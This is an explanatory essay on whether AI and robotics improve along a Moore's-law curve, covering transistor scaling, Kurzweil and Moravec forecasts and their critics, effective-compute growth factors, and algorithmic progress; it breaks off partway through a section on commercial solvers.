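# Will AI and Robotics Keep Improving on a Moore's Law Curve?

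## Moore's law and the claim that AI and robots will follow it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965. The pattern held for decades, and people came to use the name for almost any technology that improves quickly. Since the 1980s, a number of researchers, inventors and executives have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will improve along a similar curve. Their critics answer that cheaper chips do not produce better programs. The two sides have often talked about different quantities, such as transistors per chip, calculations per dollar and the skill of a program, and a doubling in one does not imply a doubling in another.

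### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a constant percentage per period. It then doubles in equal spans of time:

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the starting amount, t is the time elapsed, and T is the doubling time. If T is measured in years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
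| 24 months | 1.41× | 32× |
| 18 months | 1.59× | about 100× |
| 12 months | 2× | 1,024× |
| 4 months | 8× | about 1 billion× |

Writers use "accelerating" for two kinds of growth. In the first, T in this formula stays constant, so the absolute steps get larger (1, 2, 4, 8) while the percentage increase stays the same, and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In the second, stronger sense, T shrinks and the line bends upward. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, by which point the quantity would become infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word for a moment when machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding.

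In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under the post that human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but said that doubling times can shrink for a long while before reaching a limit, which would be dramatic even if growth never became infinite.

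### What Moore wrote

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) makes an argument about cost. When engineers add components to a small circuit, the cost per component falls, because the components share one piece of silicon and one package. If they add too many, defects ruin a growing share of the chips and the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a size in between. In 1965 that size was about 50 components, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975. The projection was bold, because he had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

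Ten years later the annual doubling had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, analyzed what had caused it. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, mostly to wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep narrowing at the old rates, but little wasted surface was left, and he thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

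Intel's *Press Kit* still gives the two-year figure and says the doubling comes with a minimal rise in cost. The 18-month figure in many popular accounts refers to chip speed, and others inferred it from Moore's numbers.

In 1965 Moore foresaw home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable telephones. But his law describes only the number of components on a chip, and he made no forecast in either paper about intelligence or about how useful a chip with twice the components would be. He asked what had caused the trend and how much longer each cause could sustain it, rather than treating it as inevitable.

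### From chips to minds and robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, linked growth in computing power to AI, which Moore had not done. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), his 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that matching the work of a human brain takes 10 trillion operations per second, and that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

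Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, revised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. This is ten times his earlier figure, because he now scaled by volume instead of counting neurons. If the trend of the 1990s continued, he expected home computers to reach the new figure before 2030.

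Moravec's argument also assumes that AI programs improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines, since a powerful computer is not necessarily an intelligent one. As evidence, he wrote that from 1960 to 1990 AI programs ran on computers that did about a million instructions per second, and the field made little headway. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive cross-country. He pictured human skills as a landscape that rising computer power floods from the bottom. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks, which implies that robots will come late.

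The history is suggestive, but it cannot separate the effect of faster hardware from that of the ideas researchers developed in the same years. In the 1970s, Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the opposite view, that existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text-recognition and speech software, made the broadest claim. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, but did not think this would matter. He argued that each way of building computers follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off. As one curve flattens, people search harder for a successor, and the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. To show this, he plotted a different quantity from the one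 in Moore's law, price-performance, which is the number of calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. His plot covered 49 machines going back to the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. By his count, integrated circuits were the fifth technology on the curve. The doubling time had also shrunk, from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and one year by 2001, so the exponential growth rate was itself increasing.

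A simple model underlies the chart, in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help engineers design their successors. That gives dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers rise exponentially too, so knowledge accumulates faster and the doubling time falls. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2050.

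The result depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. If each further gain in computing power takes more knowledge than the last (say V grows as the square root of W), the loop weakens. Exponentially rising spending then yields only ordinary exponential growth, and constant spending yields slower growth than that.

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. Exponential forecasts are much less sensitive to errors about the target than to errors about the doubling time. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a 200-fold increase takes less than eight years, but if it doubles every two years, the same increase takes about fifteen.

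Kurzweil generalised from computing to technology as a whole. He wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Ten decades, each at twice the rate of the one before, give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. It is unclear what this figure measures. Felten calculated in Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* that the claim implies 7% more progress every year, but he was unsure what "progress" meant there and thought Kurzweil wildly wrong. Kurzweil also charted a timeline of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, that arrive ever faster. The science writer Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of a book on Silicon Valley's visions of the future, points out that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend.

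In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) objected to extending Moore's law to other fields. He granted that it had predicted semiconductors well, in part because chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent heavily to meet it. Nobody had done the same for medicine or brain science. His example was the brain-machine interface, which let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts extrapolated from these figures that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020, but they ignored the great concentration that sending each bit demanded.

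In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, extended the idea to prices in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He argued that as AI takes over more work, labour gets cheaper, and so do the goods that depend on it. He asked readers to imagine the cost of housing, education and food halving every two years. For prices to fall like this across whole economies, AI would have to be capable and widely used, and land, energy and materials could no longer keep costs high.

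### The objections about software

Kurzweil called brain-scale hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come largely from scanning and copying the brain. His early critics focused on this step from hardware to software.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, had already disputed the belief that Moore's law accelerates improvements in the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described a reverse Moore's law in software, in which programs get slower and more bloated as processors get faster. His laptop had taken about an hour to index its files ten years earlier, but his new one, though far faster, had to run overnight. Part of the reason is that for many problems the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If a task on n items takes n² steps, a decade of Moore's law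 (32 times the power) handles only 5.7 times as many items. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the decade adds only five items. The rest is what Lanier called brittleness. Conventional software tends to fail rather than adapt, and the larger it grows, the more effort programmers spend on old code and on parts that do not fit together. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without unforeseen intellectual achievements.

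In *One Half of an Argument*, published on the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier that software also improves exponentially, but more slowly. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, and the price-performance of processors every year. This is a large concession, because at those rates programmers become about three times as productive over a decade while hardware improves a thousandfold. He also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of being too deep in today's difficulties to see the trend. His example was biochemists who in 1985 had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. The example is fair, but progress on a genome is easy to measure because its length is known, whereas Lanier was complaining about the quality of software, which neither man had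 a unit to measure.

Both were also thinking mostly of programs that people write by hand. Lanier admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. Moravec had noted two years earlier that programs in those areas increasingly learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A program that learns can use extra computing power to perform better without a programmer rewriting it, so the reverse Moore's law applies much less to it.

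Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near" that human-level software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which gets harder to extend as it grows because each advance exposes more detail and demands more specialised knowledge. They called this the complexity brake. Kurzweil answered that the genome limits the brain's basic design to some tens of millions of bytes after compression, and that the brain repeats the same patterns many times. Allen and Greaves could reply that a short design may still be very hard to understand. Neither side said much about the possibility that engineers might build capable systems by training them on data and still understand them poorly afterwards.

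In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential growth will continue, among seven common errors in predicting AI. His example was Apple's iPod, which doubled its storage almost yearly until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone of 2017 had 256 because hardly anyone needed more. Brooks accepted that exponential growth happens, but argued that it lasts only while physics allows it and buyers want it, and that a burst of success in AI does not prove a regular doubling.

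### Three factors in place of one

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using examples to reduce the model's errors. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the number of FLOP that a training run uses. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

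What Moore did for chips in 1975, researchers now do for AI. They split the trend into causes:

hardware per dollar × dollars spent × software efficiency = effective compute

Software efficiency rises when a new method reaches the same performance with fewer FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that the yearly growth factors are about 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for software efficiency. A developer that spends 2.5 times as much as last year, on chips that are 1.5 times as good per dollar, can do 3.75 times as many FLOP. If its methods also need only a third of the compute, the result matches what 11.25 times the compute would have given a year earlier. The report rounds this down to ten, which is a doubling about every three and a half months.

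Moore's law belongs to the first factor, which is the slowest of the three, doubling about every 20 months. With better chips alone, the AI industry would have moved at a small fraction of its recent pace. The other two factors are less dependable. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year grows more than 9,000-fold in a decade, which no industry can keep up for long. Estimates of the software factor, which Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed about, range from 3-fold to 6-fold a year, and Genewein and colleagues warn that multiplying the factors also multiplies their uncertainties.

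Even a firm figure for effective compute would measure only the input to AI, not the capability that results. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially when effective compute does. But if each equal step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces one step a year, and capability grows linearly. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

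## Why transistor density doubled on schedule, and what drives computing power now

Hardware has the longest record of the three factors in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues trace growth in compute per dollar back six decades, and for most of that time it came mainly from smaller transistors. Transistors kept shrinking on schedule partly because the physics was favorable. The industry also planned around the schedule and employed more people each decade to meet it.

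### What smaller transistors gave designers

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which machines print circuit patterns with light. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that in recent decades a new generation of printing equipment typically arrived every three years, and each one shrank the smallest printable feature by about 30%. A transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide takes up 0.49 times the area, so about twice as many fit in the same space. Memory chip makers doubled capacity again with each generation by making chips larger and improving their designs. Their chips therefore held four times as much every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months and another origin of that popular figure.

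Doubling the number of transistors was much more useful because chips could hold more of them without overheating, as the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed in 1974. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains the reasoning. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor s, which was typically 1.4 per generation. The energy the transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the wiring holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage both fall, so switching takes less energy.

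| Quantity | Change per generation | With s = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | s² | 1.96× |
| Switching speed | s | 1.4× |
| Capacitance | 1/s | 0.71× |
| Energy per switch | 1/s × 1/s² = 1/s³ | 0.36× |
| Power per area | s² × s × 1/s³ = 1 | unchanged |

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power and at about the same cost each.

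Real chips did not follow the ideal closely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) tracked microprocessors from the mid-1980s and found that power per area had risen 30-fold. For roughly the first decade, manufacturers kept the voltage at 5 volts. Once they began to lower it, designers were doubling the clock rate (the number of steps a chip takes per second) with every generation, although faster transistors alone would have allowed only a 40% increase. They did this mostly by dividing the work into shorter steps, which increased power use.

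By the mid-2000s the voltage could not fall much further. A transistor switches on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold. Some current leaks through below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold. How steeply it grows depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not help. Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, after which any cut in the supply voltage made the transistor slower. The insulating layer inside the transistor was a second limit. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this layer leaks significantly once it is less than seven atoms thick, and manufacturers redesigned it with new materials in 2007, the year clock rates stopped rising.

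The table shows why clock rates had to stop rising. If the voltage stays constant, the energy per switch falls only as 1/s, and power per area doubles with each generation. Holding the clock rate constant as well reduces that increase to 40%. Dennard returned to the problem with two IBM colleagues, Cai and Kumar, in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, which revised the scaling rules for leaky transistors and constant voltage.

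Designers could still use the extra transistors by running them in parallel. Horowitz and colleagues explained that two units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed but use less energy, because slower circuits need less energy per operation. This helps only if a task splits into parts that can run at the same time. Training an AI model splits very well because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers, so AI lost less than ordinary software did when clock rates stalled. Developers still have to pay for electricity, though, and energy efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000. Calculations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years until then, and about every 2.6 years in the following decade and a half.

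### A timetable for a whole industry

No company could build the next generation of chips alone. The chips required new printing machines, materials and etching methods that worked together. Suppliers had to keep to the same schedule, because one that was ready two years early had no customers and one that was two years late delayed everyone else.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law so heavily because Intel could keep to it only if other firms developed the equipment it needed in time. They also created industry roadmaps to set the direction and pace of the work. The American roadmap dates from 1992. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

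*International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, reproduces the American roadmap targets, which hundreds of scientists and engineers had worked on. Features were to shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007, in three-year steps. The number of logic gates (small groups of transistors) on a chip was to rise from 300,000 to 20 million over the same period, doubling about every two and a half years. Each major manufacturing technology had its own roadmap, so a maker of lenses or chemicals could see what its customers would need and when.

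IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes the doubling as a self-fulfilling prophecy that companies kept going because they feared falling behind their competitors. But a shared target cannot remove a physical limit, and Dennard scaling ended while the international roadmap was in force.

Competition pushes AI companies in the same direction, but their suppliers have no common fifteen-year timetable to plan around. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes Moore's law as a coordination device. According to the paper, AI has no single accepted pace because chips, programs and data centres improve at different speeds.

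### Eighteen times as many researchers

Doubling chip density on schedule also took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years over about 45 years, the research workforce grew by about 14% with each doubling. Research productivity, which they define as percentage growth per researcher, fell to about an eighteenth of its early 1970s level.

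The industry could afford this because it was growing. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of the American economy in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997. Better chips attracted more buyers, and the sales paid for the larger research teams that developed the next generation. The steady doubling depended on that cycle. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1970s level while their productivity fell as it did, the doubling would have slowed long ago.

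Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips are about 33 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so the commentary finds it unsurprising that it takes, by its figure, 25 times as many researchers as the first. Measured in transistors added, each researcher has become over a million times as productive. This is a fair objection to saying that progress has become "harder", but it does not help someone who wants to extrapolate the curve. A forecast of constant percentage growth needs constant percentage gains, and in chips those took steadily more research effort. Economists call this diminishing returns to research, and it may also apply to AI software.

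### Does cost fall with time or with production?

If progress in chips depended on effort and sales, the calendar may be the wrong thing to plot it against. Two formulas express the alternatives. In its general form, Moore's law has the cost of a technology falling exponentially with time:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying the cost of aeroplanes, proposed that cost falls with cumulative production:

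C(x) = C₁ · x^(−w)

C is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, and x is the total number of units the industry has made. C₀ and C₁ are starting constants, while m and w set how fast cost falls. Under Wright's law, every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, however long the doubling takes. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch, estimates w at 0.34, which means the cost per kilogram fell about 21% with each doubling of the total payload sent to space.

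The formulas look like rival theories. Moore's version makes progress depend on time alone, as if it would arrive whatever anyone did. Wright's is usually read as learning by doing, in which a factory that makes more also learns more. Yet they give the same forecasts whenever production grows exponentially. If x = x₀ · e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

C = C₁ · x₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = wg. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

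Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. For each year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier years only, forecast the later ones and measured the errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly for the reason Sahal had given. In almost every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the fitted w was close to m/g. The size of the errors depended far more on the technology than on the formula. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by.

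Telling the laws apart requires a technology whose production growth speeds up or slows down. Take a chip whose cost halves every two years while cumulative production doubles every year, which makes w one half. If production slows so that the cumulative total doubles only every two years, Moore's law predicts that cost will still halve every two years, while Wright's law predicts a halving every four. If the factories then make the same number of chips each year, under Wright's law each halving takes longer than the last. Nagy and colleagues had no such cases in their database. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over long periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over such periods.

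Whether production drives down cost, as Wright's law holds, matters for AI because its demand for chips has been growing very fast. If Wright's law is right, current spending on AI hardware makes each chip cheaper than it would otherwise have been, and a slump in spending would slow the fall in cost. A forecaster who extrapolates hardware and spending separately would then underestimate the damage from a slump. The historical data cannot settle the question. Production rose as costs fell for decades, but some of the causation must run from cost to production, since cheaper products sell better.

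### Density, cost and performance come apart

A denser chip is not automatically a cheaper one. Flamm breaks down the cost of a component as follows:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × area of chip) ÷ components per chip

Moore's law describes only the last term. To get a forecast of cost, Flamm assumed that the processing cost per area stays constant and that the area per component halves every three years. The cost per component then falls by 21% a year. The prices he collected, which he adjusted for quality, fell faster than that in most periods and much less evenly:

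| Period | Memory chips, change per year | Microprocessors, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | −40% | −38% |
| 1985–1994 | −20% | −27% |
| Late 1990s | −64% | −62% |

Density doubled roughly on schedule over these years, but prices fell three times as fast in some years as in others. Flamm doubted that the pace of the late 1990s would last.

His formula also shows how density can keep rising after cost has stopped falling. If a new generation halves the area of a transistor but doubles the cost of processing each square centimetre, each transistor costs the same as before. The 2015 edition of the international roadmap predicted that shrinking would become uneconomical in this way and, as MIT Technology Review reported, that transistors would stop getting smaller by 2021. Intel had already postponed its next generation. Manufacturers have since produced denser chips, partly by changing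 the shape of the transistor and packing the parts more tightly, so the forecast was too pessimistic about density, though it may have been more accurate about cost.

For AI, compute per dollar is the more useful measure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, which they consider perhaps the least uncertain of their growth factors. Besides smaller transistors, Lu lists other sources of growth, including better memory systems, faster links between chips, and arithmetic with less precise numbers.

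Lower precision is one source of gains in computing power that will run out. A chip can do roughly twice as many multiplications per second if each number has half as many binary digits, and AI developers have moved from 16 digits to 8 and, for some purposes, 4. Only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single digit, and models may start to perform poorly before that point.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

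The largest AI training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these runs grew by a factor of about 4 a year over the last decade. Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.7, close to their separate estimate of 2.5 for the growth in spending.

| | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | 4× | about 1 million× |
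| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 58× |
| Remainder | 2.7× | about 18,000× |

On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounted for about 29% of the growth in training compute, and the remainder for 71%. The split does not depend much on the exact growth rate. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, the remainder would be a factor of 3.3 and hardware's share would be about a quarter.

Money can enter a training run in more than one way:

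training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It cannot exceed 100%, so raising it gives developers only a one-time gain.

Training for longer also increases compute, but only up to a point. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a certain date and cannot change its chips or methods once training begins. Starting L years before that date gives L years of computing on technology that is L years old by the end. If hardware and software together improve by a factor of g each year, effective compute is proportional to L/g^L, which is largest when L = 1/ln g. If hardware improves 1.5 times a year and software 3 times, g is 4.5 and the best length is about eight months. A developer that started earlier would get less effective compute than one that waited for better chips and methods.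 In practice the limit is not sharp, because developers can adopt some improvements during a run. Even so, stretching a run from one month to eight multiplies its compute by only eight, an increase that the 4-fold annual trend reaches in a year and a half.

Growth that continues for longer than that has to come from more chips, linked into larger clusters, and so from larger budgets.

### How long budgets, power and memory can keep up

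By early 2026 AI developers had announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an annual budget of $300 billion would reach nearly $12 trillion after four years, about a tenth of the world's current annual output. Investors would fund even part of that only if AI earned enormous revenues in the meantime. The chip industry also paid for its research out of growing sales, but its share of the American economy took more than thirty years to grow roughly ninefold.

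Electricity is harder to scale up than money. Lu calculates the energy for a training run by dividing compute by energy efficiency. If compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency doubles every two years, then after four years compute has grown 256-fold and efficiency 4-fold, so a training run needs 64 times as much energy. If the first run draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, a run of the same length four years later would draw 64 gigawatts, more than the peak demand of Great Britain. Genewein and colleagues think that investments in power and in gigawatt-scale sites make rapid growth credible until the end of the decade. Bengio and colleagues say energy is one of the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030, though they find it equally plausible that progress continues at its present rate or speeds up.

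AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, because their arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Memory prices have fallen less steadily than processor prices. In Flamm's data, they fell by only 12% a year between 1991 and 1995, and then by 64% a year over the next three years. The slow period ended with an unprecedented burst of demand for personal computers, and trade disputes also contributed to the slowdown. The episode suggests that a rush of orders can slow the fall in memory prices for years, even while the technology keeps improving.

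If budgets stopped growing, better hardware alone would raise the compute of the largest training runs 58-fold in a decade instead of a million-fold. Lu relates this to a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error depends on compute. In his formula, the part of the error that training can still remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.063. A million-fold increase in compute cuts this part of the error by 58%, and a 58-fold increase cuts it by 23%. These figures leave out better methods, and error rate doesn't directly measure usefulness, but they show how much recent progress has depended on compute growing faster than chips improve.

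Running an existing model on a fixed task does not require a larger budget every year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and software would cut the cost of a given AI workload at least 4-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Most of that fall would have to come from software, where progress may slow if the compute available to researchers for developing and testing new methods stops growing.

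## How algorithms improved in older fields of computing

Researchers measured software progress in fields such as sorting, scheduling and chess long before they measured it in AI. The records go back decades, and many of the problems are defined precisely enough that researchers can compare old and new programs on the same machine. In several of these fields, better algorithms contributed about as much as better hardware, but the improvements from algorithms came much less regularly.

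### Three meanings of software progress

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. If someone finds one that needs fewer steps, every computer that runs it solves the problem faster, which raises effective compute. "Software progress" can also mean that programmers get more done in a day or that programs waste less of the machine's power, but the record on both is much poorer.

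The best-known argument about programmer productivity is "No Silver Bullet", a 1986 essay by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. He predicted that no single new tool or method would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Programmers spend part of their time working out exactly what a complicated program should do and part of it writing the code, and better tools mostly help with the code. If writing code takes less than nine-tenths of their time, even a tool that eliminated that work would not make them ten times as productive. Kurzweil's estimate of a roughly threefold gain per decade is compatible with Brooks's prediction.

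The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in 1995 that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. This became known as Wirth's law, and it is the same complaint as Lanier's reverse Moore's law. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, can recover some of the lost speed. But the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated in the late 1990s that advances in compilers double the speed of programs only every 18 years, or about 4% a year.

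A simple program can waste most of a computer's speed. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of random numbers. A simple Python program took more than two minutes, while a well-tuned library took 40 milliseconds, making it over 3,000 times as fast. A programmer can make this kind of gain only once, because a program that already uses the machine well has little waste left to remove.

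### Thirty-one years of hardware progress at once

Finding a better algorithm can also be a one-time gain, but a much larger one. Suppose a company wants to put n names in alphabetical order. A simple method compares every name with every other, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two. It takes about 20 rounds of halving to get from a million names down to single names, and each round handles every name once, so the total is about n log₂ n steps. For a million names, the gain is

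n² ÷ (n log₂ n) = 1,000,000 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 50,000

A computer whose speed doubles every two years needs about 31 years to improve that much. The company gets the whole gain on the day it changes methods, with no further gain of that kind afterward. The gain also depends on the length of the list. For a thousand names, it is only 100-fold, equal to about 13 years of doublings.

Nobody can repeat this improvement in sorting, because mathematicians have proved a lower bound, a minimum number of steps that any method needs. Each comparison of two names has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. A list of n names can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the method has to distinguish them all, so 2ᵏ must be at least n!. For example, three names have six possible orders, but two comparisons can distinguish at most four cases, so some lists need a third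 comparison.

Sorting a million names by comparison takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort never needs more than 19 million. A better comparison sort can therefore reduce the worst case by at most about 2.5%.

The bound applies only to methods that compare items. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, a program can count how often each value occurs and write the list out in order, which takes a number of steps proportional to n. Sorting can't take fewer than n steps, though, since any program has to read each item at least once.

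### How 113 families of algorithms improved

Sorting might be unusual, so Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked at algorithms in general. They took 113 problems that 57 textbooks treated as important, and traced the history of each through more than 1,100 research papers. They called the algorithms that solve one problem a family. An algorithm counted as an improvement if it reduced the way the number of steps grows with n in the worst case, for example from n² to n log n. The improvement is the ratio of the old number of steps to the new one, and the yearly rate over t years is

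(old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1

They compared these rates with the growth in processor speed on a standard test.

| Size of problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these large gains came from finding a method whose number of steps grew as a power of the problem size, n, rather than exponentially. No realistic amount of hardware could have done the same. At n = 100, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is impractical on any computer, while one that takes n³ steps needs only a million.

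Even the successful families of algorithms improved in a few large jumps, whereas processor speed rose smoothly. For example, the first method for finding the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum, in 1977, took n³ steps. Within five years researchers had reduced this to n², then n log n, and finally n. For a million numbers this is a trillion-fold gain, which the Computing Community Consortium (2024), an American research organisation, contrasts with a 30,000-fold gain from hardware over thirty years. The number of steps has not fallen since 1982 and cannot fall further, because any method has to read all n numbers.

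Progress on these textbook problems has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved about a third of the families then known. Sherry and Thompson could not tell why. Some families may have reached their lower bounds, the remaining ideas may be harder to find, or researchers may have moved on to approximate methods.

Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, so a method that takes 1,000n steps looks as good as one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants in the 65% of families where they could, and found that ignoring them made almost no difference. Matrix multiplication, the operation on tables of numbers that takes up most of AI training, is a notable exception. The methods with the best growth rates since 1990 have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever used them.

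They also left out approximate methods, which include most of machine learning. They suggested that better algorithms matter especially in machine learning because its datasets are so large, but their data cannot confirm this.

### The record of commercial solvers

Linear programming has one of the best practical records of algorithmic improvement. It finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, such as a plan for how much of each crude oil a refinery should buy. Mixed-integer programming is much harder because some quantities, such as the number of ships to send, must be whole numbers. Companies sell programs called solvers for both, and anyone with the old releases can run them on a modern computer to separate the effect of software from that of hardware.

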